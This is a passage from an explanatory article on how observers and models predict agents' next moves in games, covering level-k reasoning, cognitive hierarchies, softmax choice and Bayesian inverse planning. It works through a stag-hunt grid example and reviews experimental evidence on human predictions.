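# Predicting Other Agents' Next Moves in Games: Level-k Reasoning, Inverse Planning and the Evidence from Human Predictions

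## What it means to predict another agent's next move

Next-action prediction is the task of giving a probability for each move an agent could make next. People do this whenever they watch others play a game, and researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have built models that try to reproduce these predictions. In one such game, three hunters, A, B and C, share a grid with two stags and two hares. On each turn every hunter steps one square up, down, left or right, or stays put, and all three move at once. A hare never moves and gives one point to the hunter who steps onto it. A stag runs from any hunter who comes near, so hunters have to corner it, and at least two must enter its square at the same time to catch it and split 20 points. The game ends with the first catch. An observer, who need not be a player, watches a few turns and then predicts where each hunter will step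 next. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) showed nine scenes of this kind to 37 people in the United States and compared their answers with the output of several models.

Level-k reasoning and inverse planning are two ways to predict an agent's next move. In a level-k model, each player picks the move with the highest payoff, assuming the others reason one step less than it does. The lowest-level player does not reason about the others at all. Inverse planning starts from the moves already made. The observer considers which goals or plans would make those moves sensible, weights them by Bayes' rule and uses them to predict the next move.

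An observer can combine level-k reasoning with inverse planning, for example by inferring from someone's moves how many steps ahead that person thinks. The two approaches differ more deeply on joint planning, which means choosing several agents' actions together, as if one planner controlled them, to maximise their total reward. Ordinary level-k reasoning cannot represent joint planning, because each hunter plans alone against a forecast of what the others will do. Inverse planning can, provided the modeller includes "B and C are hunting the stag as a pair" among the candidate explanations. We therefore need to find out whether people who watch a game expect joint plans, and how badly a model that cannot represent such plans reproduces their forecasts.

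### Games played over several turns

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. The state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. On the grid, the state is the positions of the hunters and the animals. An action is a move available to an agent, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Predicting hunter B's next action means estimating B's policy for the current state only.

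A reward is the number an agent receives after a move. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the standard treatment, in which an agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Modellers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every turn of delay. With γ = 0.9, ten points two turns away are worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 points now.

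A stochastic game puts these pieces together for several agents. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea, and *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) gives a plain description: at each step the game is in some state, the players choose actions simultaneously, each gets a payoff that depends on the state and on everybody's actions, and the game moves, possibly by chance, to a new state. Some authors call this a Markov game. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) writes a two-player stag hunt in this form. The value of a state s to player i is then

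Vᵢ(s) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

where R₀ is player i's reward on the current turn, R₁ the reward on the next, and E stands for the average over all the ways the game might go. That average depends on the policies of both players, and this is what makes prediction hard. Nobody can say what a step towards the stag is worth to A without some view of what B will do.

The usual way round the difficulty is to hold the other players fixed. A best response is the action or policy that pays an agent most, given what it expects the others to do. As *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) explains, once the others follow fixed policies the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and a best response always exists. To find it, one computes for each action a value Q(s, a): the expected reward from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. Shum and colleagues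 use the standard recursion,

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next, T is the probability of reaching it, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. For each possible next state, one adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best move from that state, then weights the total by how likely the state is.

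The formula includes the other hunters through T, because where the game goes next depends on their moves too. Two observers can agree that B is perfectly rational and still disagree about B's next step because they have put different policies for C into T. A level-k model uses the policy of a C slightly less sophisticated than B. A joint planner computes Q for B's and C's moves as a pair, with their rewards added together, so it doesn't have to guess what C will do.

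### Allowing for mistakes

An agent that always plays a best response picks the action with the highest Q every time. People don't, and an observer who gave zero probability to every other action would have to abandon a correct explanation the first time a hunter slipped. The common remedy is softmax choice, under which better actions are more probable but no action is impossible:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

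The denominator sums over all the available actions, so the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. Suppose two actions are worth 2 points and 1 point. At β = 0 the agent picks the better one half the time, at β = 1 about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 about 99%.

Only differences in Q multiplied by β matter here, so doubling all the rewards in a game has the same effect as doubling β. A β from one experiment therefore cannot be used unchanged in another whose rewards are in different units. The sign in front of β also varies. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a minus sign because its Q is the estimated cost of a plan, so lower is better.

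In a model of the hunters, β also describes how often they err, whereas in a model of the observer, which is how Shum and colleagues use it, β is how reliable the observer believes the hunters to be. That belief may be wrong.

### Predicting, choosing and inferring

Researchers can use the scene on the grid to collect three kinds of data from a person. They get prediction data by asking where hunter B will step next, choice data by having the person control B and recording the steps, and inference data by asking whether B and C are working together or which animal B is after. The evidence suggests that these data do not all reflect the same underlying theory in the person's head, so a model that fits one kind may not fit the others.

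People often don't act on their own predictions of what an opponent will do. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 one-shot games with three options per player and state how likely they thought each of the opponent's options was. On average, the action a person chose was not a best response to their own stated prediction in almost half of the games. The predictions also showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions did. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found more agreement in ten games of the same size, where 67.2% of actions were best responses to stated predictions. A level of reasoning estimated from a person's choices may therefore well be wrong for their predictions.

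Predictions can also differ a lot from what the players go on to do, so a model that forecast the players perfectly could be a poor model of the people predicting them. Hyndman, Özbay and colleagues (2012), in *Belief formation*, replayed 20-round games to 91 outside observers and paid them for forecasting one player's next choice among three options. On the study's accuracy scale, which runs from 0 to 1, an observer who always gave each option a probability of one third would score 0.667. In three of the four games the average observer scored below that (0.656, 0.644 and 0.642), and nearly half the observers would have earned more with the uniform forecast. The fourth game, in which the players settled early into a fixed pattern, was much easier, with an average score of 0.820.

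The word "prediction" is used loosely, so it is easy to miss what kind of data a study provides. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), for example, reports next-action predictions, but it scores them against what scripted and human agents did, so its evidence is choice data.

Inferring an agent's goal differs from predicting its next move for a simpler reason, which is that goals and moves don't match one to one. If a stag and a hare both lie to B's left, an observer can be certain that B will step left and have no idea which animal B wants. An observer can also be sure that B and C are after the same stag but unable to predict B's next step, because B can reach it equally fast by going up or right.

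Even with the type of data settled, the way researchers ask for a forecast affects the answer. In *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, Palfrey and Wang (2009) had 48 Princeton students watch the opening rounds of games other people had played and forecast the next choice, under three payment schemes. One scheme paid in proportion to the probability the student had put on the choice that then occurred, which rewards exaggeration. A student who believes that one option has a 60% chance earns 0.52 on average by reporting 60%, and 0.58 by reporting 90%, the highest forecast the experiment allowed. Forecasts under this scheme were on average 19.4 percentage points from fifty-fifty. The other two schemes were "proper" scoring rules, under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. Both should elicit honest forecasts, yet the average distances from fifty-fifty were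 16.4 and 10.2 points.

Shum and colleagues had each participant pick the single most likely action for each hunter, and used the distribution of picks as the human forecast. This can exaggerate people's confidence. If all 37 participants think there is a 60% chance that B goes left, all 37 will pick left, and the forecast will be 100%. The researchers set β to 5 for this task, compared with 1 for the task in which people rated teams on a slider, because a forced pick is more clear-cut than a graded rating. The value of β therefore partly reflects the form of the question, as well as hunters' mistakes.

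### Scoring a model against people

The comparisons between models and people mostly use two measures, the correlation R and the root mean square error (RMSE). For each move a hunter could make in each scene, both measures pair the model's probability with the average human forecast. R ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs lie along a straight line. RMSE measures the typical gap between the two values in a pair. It is the square root of the average squared difference, so it is zero when the model matches the average human forecasts exactly.

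Suppose people on average assign a probability of 0.60 to one of a hunter's five moves and 0.10 to each of the others. Three models might do as follows.

| Model's forecast for the five moves | R | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28, then 0.18 for each of the others | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 1.00, then 0 for each of the others | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 for every move | undefined | 0.20 |

The timid model in the top row and the overconfident one below it both get a perfect R, though neither is close to what people said. Legates and McCabe (1999), writing about water and climate models in *Evaluating the use of "goodness-of-fit" measures in hydrologic and hydroclimatic model validation*, point out that correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or a difference in scale, so a bad model can score well. RMSE does register those errors, but it is identical for the overconfident model, which correctly identifies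 the move people favour, and the uniform model, which gives every move the same probability. Legates and McCabe recommend reporting a relative measure of fit alongside an absolute one such as RMSE.

Even together, R and RMSE leave a good deal out. Taatgen and van Rijn point out in *Nice Graphs, Good R2, but Still a Poor Fit?* that neither has an agreed threshold for a good value, and that the model with the better score can be the worse explanation. They compared two models of how people reproduce time intervals. The model with the better R² (the square of R) and RMSE worked quite differently from the participants. After hearing that a short interval had been too short, people lengthened the next one by about 110 milliseconds, while this model lengthened it by 487 and the model with the worse scores by 170. A forecasting model could likewise match the average human forecast by accident, while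 making the wrong inferences about who is hunting with whom.

Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the observers are sure B goes left and half are sure B goes right, the average is the same as if everyone were undecided. Both scores measure agreement with people, so neither measures whether the people were right.

### Two hunters and a stag

The three-hunter scene is too big to work through by hand, so we use a smaller one with two hunters, A and B. Each commits to one target, the stag or a hare. If they reach the stag together, they split its 20 points and get 10 each. A hunter who reaches the stag alone gets nothing. A single hunter can catch a hare, which gives 1 point.

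On each turn, a hunter has five possible moves: up, down, left, right or stay. The stag stands still in this version, and each hunter is two moves away from it along a single route, so only one of the five moves brings a hunter closer. Future rewards are not discounted. Before anyone has moved, an observer has to assign a probability to each of A's five possible first moves, and do the same for B.

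## Level-k: forecasting a move by limited recursion

To forecast A's first move, an observer must estimate what A expects B to do. But B's move depends on what B expects from A, and this regress has no natural end. A level-k model stops it after a few steps. The modeller first chooses a policy for level-0 agents, which do not reason about the others. A level-1 agent plays a best response to that policy, a level-2 agent plays a best response to level 1, and so on.

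The usual illustration is a guessing game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so level 1 names 33, level 2 names 22 and level 3 names 15. According to Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, the economist Rosemarie Nagel used this game in 1995 for the first laboratory experiment designed to study this kind of reasoning.

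People differ in how far they reason, so the forecast for a player of unknown level is a weighted average. Write πₖ(a) for the probability that a level-k player takes action a, and D(k) for the share of players at level k. Then

πₖ = a best response to πₖ₋₁

P(a) = Σ D(k) × πₖ(a)

where the sum runs over all the levels. A level-k player and an outside observer make different forecasts here. The player is sure that the others follow πₖ₋₁, so someone who plays at level 2 predicts level-1 behaviour. The observer isn't committed to any one level and can use the whole mixture.

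In a cognitive hierarchy, which the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, the player also expects a mixture. A level-k player responds to all the lower levels in proportion to their true shares:

μₖ(a) = Σ D(m) πₘ(a) / Σ D(m), with both sums over m = 0 to k − 1

πₖ = a best response to μₖ

The shares of players at each level usually follow a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter, τ, is the average level. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 player then believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1.

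The quantal, or noisy, version puts softmax choice in place of the best response. If U(a, μ) is the expected payoff of action a when the other player follows μ,

πₖ(a) = exp(βU(a, μₖ)) / Σ exp(βU(a′, μₖ))

Quantal level-k replaces μₖ with πₖ₋₁. In most noisy versions, higher-level players know that lower-level players make mistakes. The oldest noisy version, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson published in 1994, also lets a level-2 player be wrong about how often level-1 players make mistakes.

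### Games that last several turns

In a one-shot game U comes straight from the table of payoffs. On the grid the modeller has to plan ahead on A's behalf, and does so by fixing B's policy at level k − 1. The chance that A's move a leads from state s to state s′ is then

Tₖ(s′ | s, a) = Σ πₖ₋₁(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over B's possible moves b. Putting Tₖ into the recursion for Q from the previous section gives the value of each of A's moves, and softmax turns those values into a forecast. For A at level 2, the modeller writes down A's level-0 policy, solves B's level-1 problem against it, and then solves A's problem against the B that comes out. Each level costs one more single-agent planning problem. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) uses this construction for a game in which a person defends a cloud system against an automated attacker, with the attacker at level 0 and the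 defender at level 1.

With a third hunter, C, the modeller sums over every combination of B's and C's moves. The probability of each combination is the product of their separate probabilities, because B and C respond to the same state but choose independently.

### The two hunters

Suppose a level-0 hunter chooses among the five moves at random. If a level-1 hunter A goes for the stag, B must arrive at the same moment, because each hunter commits to a target and A can't wait beside the stag. B arrives in time only by making the one right move twice in a row, which has probability 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. The stag is therefore worth 10 × 1/25 = 0.4 points to A on average, and the hare is worth 1, so level 1 hunts the hare. A level-2 hunter expects a partner who hunts the hare, which makes the stag worth nothing, so level 2 and every higher level also hunt the hare. The cognitive hierarchy gives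 the same answer, because a partner drawn from any mixture of random walkers and hare hunters reaches the stag with probability at most 1/25.

Now suppose a level-0 player chooses between the two targets by coin toss and walks straight to its choice. The stag is then worth 10 × 1/2 = 5 to a level-1 player, who hunts it. A level-2 player expects its partner to always hunt the stag, so the stag is worth 10 to it, and it hunts the stag too, as does every higher level.

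A hunter breaks even when 10p = 1, where p is the probability that the partner turns up, so a hunter who thinks p is above 10% should go for the stag. That probability is 4% under one level-0 policy and 50% under the other.

To forecast A's first move, suppose that the stag and the hare lie in different directions and that a third of hunters are at level 0, which is close to some estimates from the matrix games below. If level 0 moves at random, A steps towards the stag with probability 1/3 × 1/5, or about 7%. If level 0 tosses a coin, the probability is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3, or about 83%. The payoffs and the rationality of the higher levels are the same in both cases.

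This is typical of coordination games, in which players gain by matching what the others do. In the guessing game each extra level changes the answer, but in the stag hunt the best response is to hunt whatever the other player hunts, so the higher levels make the same choice as level 1. A level-k forecast of hare therefore mostly reflects the modeller's assumption about level 0.

When choices are noisy, a higher level does not always inherit the choice of the level below. Suppose that hunters choose between the two targets by softmax with the same β, and that higher levels know about lower levels' mistakes. A level-1 hunter then sometimes goes for the stag by mistake, and if the chance of that exceeds 10%, level 2 should go for the stag. Starting from the level 0 that moves at random, the probabilities of hunting the stag are as follows.

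| Level | Exact best response | β = 5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The switch comes at level 2 when β = 1, but only at level 4 when β = 5. Most estimates put most people below level 4, so level 0 determines the forecast as long as hunters make few mistakes and think only a few steps ahead.

### Choosing level 0

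Modellers traditionally assume that a level-0 player moves at random, but the hunter example shows how odd that can be on a grid, since nobody with a goal moves that way. *Bounded Reasoning* follows earlier work by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues and instead uses a level-0 agent that pursues its own goal without any model of the other player.

Level 0 needs some limit, because a sufficiently clever level 0 would do the reasoning that the higher levels are supposed to add. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2020) proposes calling a rule strategic if it both responds to the other players' payoffs and gives some weight to the agent's own. A rule that doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs is therefore non-strategic. Such rules include tossing a coin, choosing the action with the largest possible payoff, and choosing the action with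 the largest guaranteed payoff. In the stag hunt, the second rule predicts that a hunter will go for the stag, and the third predicts the hare. The definition therefore keeps strategic reasoning out of level 0, but the forecast still depends on which non-strategic rule is used.

"At random" is ambiguous here too, just as the hunters could choose randomly among moves or among targets. Lin and Palfrey study this ambiguity in the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. A level-0 player who decides at random on each turn takes at the first opportunity half the time. If players must instead choose in advance the turn on which they would take, a player with three turns has four plans (one for each turn, plus always passing), and a random choice among them takes at the first opportunity only a quarter of the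 time. Higher-level players respond to level-0 play, so the model predicts that the game ends sooner when people play turn by turn than when they choose plans in advance. Lin and Palfrey checked this prediction against an experiment by García-Pola and colleagues with four centipede games. The predicted difference appeared in three games, and the fourth showed no difference, as the model also predicted.

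In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined whether real people imagine the level 0 that modellers assume. They put 72 students into teams of two and had each one send the teammate a suggested choice and a message arguing for it. Research assistants read the messages to identify the starting point of the reasoning. In the guessing game the students suggested 36.6 on average, almost the same as the 36.7 in Nagel's first round. Those who described a starting point expected unsophisticated players to choose 57.6 on average. The eleven students whose own messages showed no strategic reasoning suggested 49.8 on average, which is not reliably different from 57.6.

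The match did not hold in the researchers' other game. Each team chose one of ten boxes in a row, containing the numbers 19 down to 11 and then 20 at the right-hand end. It earned the number in its box, plus a bonus of 20 for choosing the box just to the left of the other team's. Only 12 of the 31 level-0 students chose the 20, which is the choice usually assumed for level 0. The other students' beliefs about level 0 matched neither that assumption nor the actual choices. A model of observers should start from the level 0 that observers imagine, even if real unsophisticated players do something else.

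### How well the models predict choices

Most of the evidence is choice data from one-shot matrix games, in which two players choose once and at the same time from a table of payoffs.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared five models on data pooled from ten earlier experiments, with 142 games and 13,863 choices. Level-k with random errors, the Poisson cognitive hierarchy without errors, and quantal level-k use fixed levels of reasoning. Quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection have softmax noise but no fixed levels. In quantal response equilibrium, everyone responds noisily to everyone else's actual, noisy play. In noisy introspection, each further step of "I think that you think" adds more noise. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model's parameters on nine tenths of the games and scored it on the rest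 by how much more probable it made people's choices than uniform guessing did.

On the pooled data, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy predicted better than the two models built on noise alone, but worse on several of the individual data sets. Quantal level-k, which has both levels and noise, was generally the best of the five. Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others', predicted poorly. In 82% of the games, at least one person made a move that has probability zero in every equilibrium. Wright and Leyton-Brown dealt with this by adding random errors, which made up well over half of the resulting prediction.

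They then tested 29 variations of quantal level-k on the pooled data. The scores below are exponents of ten, so a score of 100 means the model made the observed choices 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable than uniform guessing did. These ratios are enormous because a small advantage on each choice multiplies over many choices.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal level-k, level 1 at most | 2 | 87.4 |
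| Quantal level-k, original version, up to level 2 | 5 | 108.7 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, Poisson shares | 2 | 110.5 |
| Quantal level-k, up to level 3, misjudged noise allowed | 7 | 113.5 |

Going from one level to two gives the largest gain, and the gains after that are small. The seven-parameter model's score also varied much more across splits of the data. Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the two-parameter cognitive hierarchy. Their caution about extra parameters has some support, because a model had the same rank on the fitting games and on new games only 45% of the time.

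The researchers who proposed the cognitive hierarchy model suggested τ = 1.5 as a general guess. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate 0.70 to 0.76 for the version without noise and 1.12 for the quantal version. A τ of 1.12 puts about a third of players at level 0. *General Social Agents* (2025) still uses 1.5 for a benchmark forecast of 1,500 new games.

More recent work uses larger data sets and neural networks to find what the simple models miss. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games with two options per player. They trained a network to predict the choices directly and scored other models on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% matches the network. Nash equilibrium scored 24%, and a level-1 model with softmax noise and risk aversion scored 82%. The score rose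 to 97% when a second kind of network set the level and the noise separately for each game, and was 96% when everyone was held at level 2 and only the noise varied. The main difference between games is therefore how reliably people find their own best option, more than how well they judge the opponent's. Using a single β for all games is a weakness that a forecaster on the stag-hunt grid might also run into.

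d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, kept the levels and let a network learn level 0. They had a puzzle to clear up first. An earlier network called GameNet, which also combined a learned level 0 with higher levels, predicted best when its designers treated every player as level 0, as if nobody reasoned strategically. d'Eon and colleagues proved that GameNet's level 0 could itself compute a noisy best response to an opponent, so the strategic reasoning may just have moved house. Their own network squeezes the two players' payoffs from each outcome into one number before it does anything else, and they proved that this stops it from computing such a response.

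On 366 games and 26,553 observations, this restricted level 0 with a quantal cognitive hierarchy on top predicted as well as GameNet and far better than the same hierarchy on a uniform level 0. Without the hierarchy it did worse than the uniform baseline, so the higher levels do improve its predictions. But the fitted share of level-0 players rose to over 70%, from 33% with the uniform version. How deeply people seem to think therefore depends on what the modeller assumes about non-strategic players. A level 0 that considered only a player's own payoffs lost most of the improvement, which counts somewhat against describing level 0 with a simple rule of thumb.

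### What people say their opponents will do

If people held level-k beliefs, their choices would fit their predictions. A person who acts at level 2 would predict that the opponent plays at level 1. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found in an experiment that people's choices often weren't best responses to their own stated predictions. They fitted a statistical model to the choices and predictions together, and even after allowing for people's mistakes, they rejected the hypothesis that the two were consistent. In a working-paper version of the study, they suggest that people pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they state a prediction than when they play.

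That suggestion can be put in terms of levels. A level-1 player assumes the opponent moves at random, and so has no reason to study the opponent's payoffs. If asked what the opponent will do, the same person may look at those payoffs for the first time and predict a level-1 move. This person plays at level 1 but predicts like a level-2 player, so a level estimated from their choices would be one step too low for their predictions.

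Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, found that only just over half of players' choices were best responses, even after a structured deliberation. Other studies found choices and predictions more consistent. Rey-Biel's participants acted on their own predictions more often, and in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium predicted 78% of actions and did better than simple level-k models. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, cite a repeated-game study by Danz and colleagues that estimated people's levels separately from their choices and their predictions, and found them largely the same. The mismatch between choices and predictions probably varies with the game, but nobody has yet worked out how.

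Gill and Rosokha also explain why choices alone often can't reveal a level. Their 394 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. At the start of each match, a student picked one of ten strategies for the whole match, and in the first and last matches also said how likely the others were to pick each one. A student who always defects may believe that the others choose at random, a level-1 belief, or that they will always defect, a level-2 belief, and only the stated prediction distinguishes the two. Using both choices and predictions, Gill and Rosokha could place a substantial fraction of the students at level 1 or level 2, and more of them were at level 2 in the last match than in the first.

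A hunter's move may not reveal their level either. If level 0 moves at random, a hunter who goes for the hare could be at level 1, 2 or 10. Asking hunters to predict their partner's next step at least separates level-1 hunters, who expect a random step, from those at higher levels.

### A move that should not have happened

In a game with several turns, a player's assumption about the opponent can be proved false partway through. Suppose A is at level 2 and expects B to hunt the hare, but B's first step is towards the stag. With exact best responses, A had given that step probability zero. Lin and Palfrey describe the standard approach, in which A continues from the new position as though B were still at level 1. An observer who used this approach to forecast A's next move would have to assume that A had learned nothing from B's first step.

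They trace the problem to two features of standard level-k: the player puts all its belief on a single level, and it ignores what has already happened. Softmax noise makes every move possible but doesn't change A's beliefs. The cognitive hierarchy does better because a player at level 2 or above already gives some probability to several levels. Lin and Palfrey's dynamic version lets the player revise those probabilities as it observes moves. In the basic form of this version, level 0 moves at random, so no move contradicts the player's beliefs. Schipper and Zhou independently developed another solution.

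The drawback is that A has to attribute every surprising move to the least sophisticated type. If level 0 moves at random and the higher levels best-respond exactly, a B who steps towards the stag must be at level 0, because all the higher levels go for the hare. A then concludes that B is moving at random and will probably make a poor move next. I think most people watching would instead conclude that B wants the stag.

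### Opponents who may think further ahead

In a level-k model, every player believes they reason further than the others, so the model leaves out people who suspect that their opponent reasons further. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) designed an experiment to find out how many such people there are.

They used two games. In the first, the opponent has one option that is best whatever the player does, so a player needs only to believe that the opponent is rational to predict the choice and secure exactly 12 Canadian dollars. In the second, the opponent's choice is harder to predict. Players who reason at level 2 or above conclude that the opponent will pick one of two middle options, and can then expect more than 12 dollars. A player who believes the opponent is rational but can't predict their choice has to consider all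 four of the opponent's options, one of which would leave players who made the most popular choice with nothing. Level-k players should therefore value the second game more, while people who can't model the opponent may prefer the first.

The 235 participants chose an action in each game and then reported how much each game was worth to them through a list of choices between playing it and taking a sure sum. The main analysis covers the 343 choices by people who had played the strategic option in the first game. In 55.1% of these, the participant valued the first game at least as highly as the second, contrary to the level-k prediction. Among participants who were confident that the opponent was rational, the figure was 63.5%. Two further games controlled for a preference for small games or games with a simple equilibrium, and the share stayed at about half.

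It is less clear whether the participants who did not fit level-k thought their opponent was smarter than they were. Each participant faced both an undergraduate and a doctoral student in economics. If fear of a smarter opponent were the cause, fewer participants should have fit level-k against the doctoral student. But 71.5% of participants fit level-k against both opponents or neither, and the rest split fairly evenly, with 12.5% fitting it only against the undergraduate and 16% only against the doctoral student. The results fit a general difficulty in predicting other people at least as well as they fit deference to a smarter opponent.

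Halevy and colleagues propose 2-rationalizability as an alternative to level-k. It requires only that a player is rational and believes the opponent is rational, and it allows any expectation consistent with that. It accommodates the participants level-k fails to explain, but it is of little use for forecasting because it gives a set of possible actions without probabilities. In their second game, it rules out none of the opponent's four options. In the case of the two hunters, chasing the stag is rational for a hunter who expects the other to join, and chasing the hare is rational for one who doesn't. 2-rationalizability allows both, so it doesn't help an observer predict A's first step.

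## Inverse planning: from observed moves to a forecast

Someone who sees B step towards the stag will probably conclude that B wants the stag and will step the same way again. Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. A planner works out which moves would achieve a goal, and the observer works backwards from the moves to the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, trace the idea to philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who held that we expect people to pursue what they want efficiently, given what they believe. They also cite evidence that six-month-old infants already treat simple movements as aimed at a goal and expect later movements to serve the same goal.

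### The calculation

The observer lists the goals the agent might have and gives each goal g a prior probability P(g), its probability before the agent has moved. The priors can be equal or favour some goals. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, goals closer to the agent have higher priors.

For each goal g, the observer then solves a planning problem to find how good each move would be if the agent had that goal. This gives the values Q_g(s, a), which the softmax formula from the first section turns into a policy π_g(a | s).

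Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applies this to an agent in a maze that receives a penalty for every move until it reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest route. β controls how much an observer can learn from a move. At β = 0 the agent moves at random whatever its goal, so an observer learns nothing about the goal from its moves.

Bayes' rule scores each goal by how probable it makes the moves so far. If the agent took actions a₁ to aₜ in states s₁ to sₜ,

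P(g | a₁…aₜ) = P(g) × π_g(a₁ | s₁) × … × π_g(aₜ | sₜ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same product over all the goals on the list. Dividing by Z makes the results, called posterior probabilities, add up to one. The forecast for the next move is the average of the policies, weighted by these probabilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(g | a₁…aₜ) × π_g(a | s)

This last step is model averaging. In the formulas, g can be a goal, a level of reasoning, a division of the players into teams, or a computer program, as in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*.

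### A hunter's next step

Suppose hunter A is several moves from the stag. A hunter who wants the stag steps towards it with probability 0.9, and a hunter who wants the hare does so with probability 0.2, perhaps by mistake or because the two routes overlap. The observer initially considers the two goals equally likely, so the forecast probability of a step towards the stag is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

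A then takes one such step. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the stag and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the hare, so the posterior probability that A wants the stag is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The new forecast is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.77. The table continues the example and compares these forecasts with those of an observer who considers only the most probable goal.

| Moves so far | Probability that A wants the stag | Averaged forecast of a step towards the stag | Forecast from the most probable goal |
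|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 | Tie |
| One towards the stag | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Two towards the stag | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One towards the stag, then one elsewhere | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Each step towards the stag multiplies the odds that the hunter's goal is the stag by 4.5, and each step elsewhere divides them by 8. The averaged forecast moves gradually, while the forecast based only on the most probable goal jumps to 0.90 after one step and can drop to 0.20 after the next. If the assumed numbers are right, the averaged forecast is also accurate, since 77% of hunters who have taken one step towards the stag will take another.

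*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) compared the two approaches in simulations where a robot infers what another agent wants and plans around it. In one scenario, the robot that relied on the most probable estimate made overconfident moves, and both agents would try to enter an intersection at once and then have to brake. The robot that used the whole posterior avoided this, but in another scenario it was slightly too cautious, and the robot that used the single estimate was more efficient. These results concern how well a robot acts, so they aren't evidence of how people forecast.

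Group data may not settle that question either. Suppose each observer commits to one goal after A's first step, 82% to the stag and 18% to the hare. Their average forecast is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, which is again 0.77. A model that averages over goals can therefore match a group's mean forecast even if nobody in the group averages.

### What people infer, and what they predict

The best-known test of inverse planning against human judgments is the 2009 study by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum. Participants from MIT's subject pool watched a dot move through a simple maze and were told it was an intelligent alien. They judged what the alien wanted in two of the three experiments and predicted where it would go in the other.

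Baker and colleagues compared four models, which differ in the goals they allow. In the single-goal model, the agent pursues one destination until it gets there. In the changing-goal model, the agent may pick a new destination after any move. In the subgoal model, the agent may visit one place on the way to another. The fourth model is a simple rule based only on the most recent move, in which the agent is heading wherever that move pointed. The figures are correlations with people's average judgments, which the researchers cross-validated to guard against overfitting.

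| Task | People | Kind of data | Single goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate which goal the agent has now | 16 | Inference | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Rate which goal it had earlier on its path | 16 | Inference | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Rate which of two routes it will take | 23 | Prediction | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first task, participants saw 99 paths, each of which stopped partway, and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. The last-move rule matched their ratings almost as well as the best planning model did, because most paths headed fairly directly for one goal. The models' predictions differed in mazes where a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to goal B. When the agent walked around the wall instead, and its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. An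 agent heading for B would have used the gap. The last-move rule predicted about equal ratings for the two goals.

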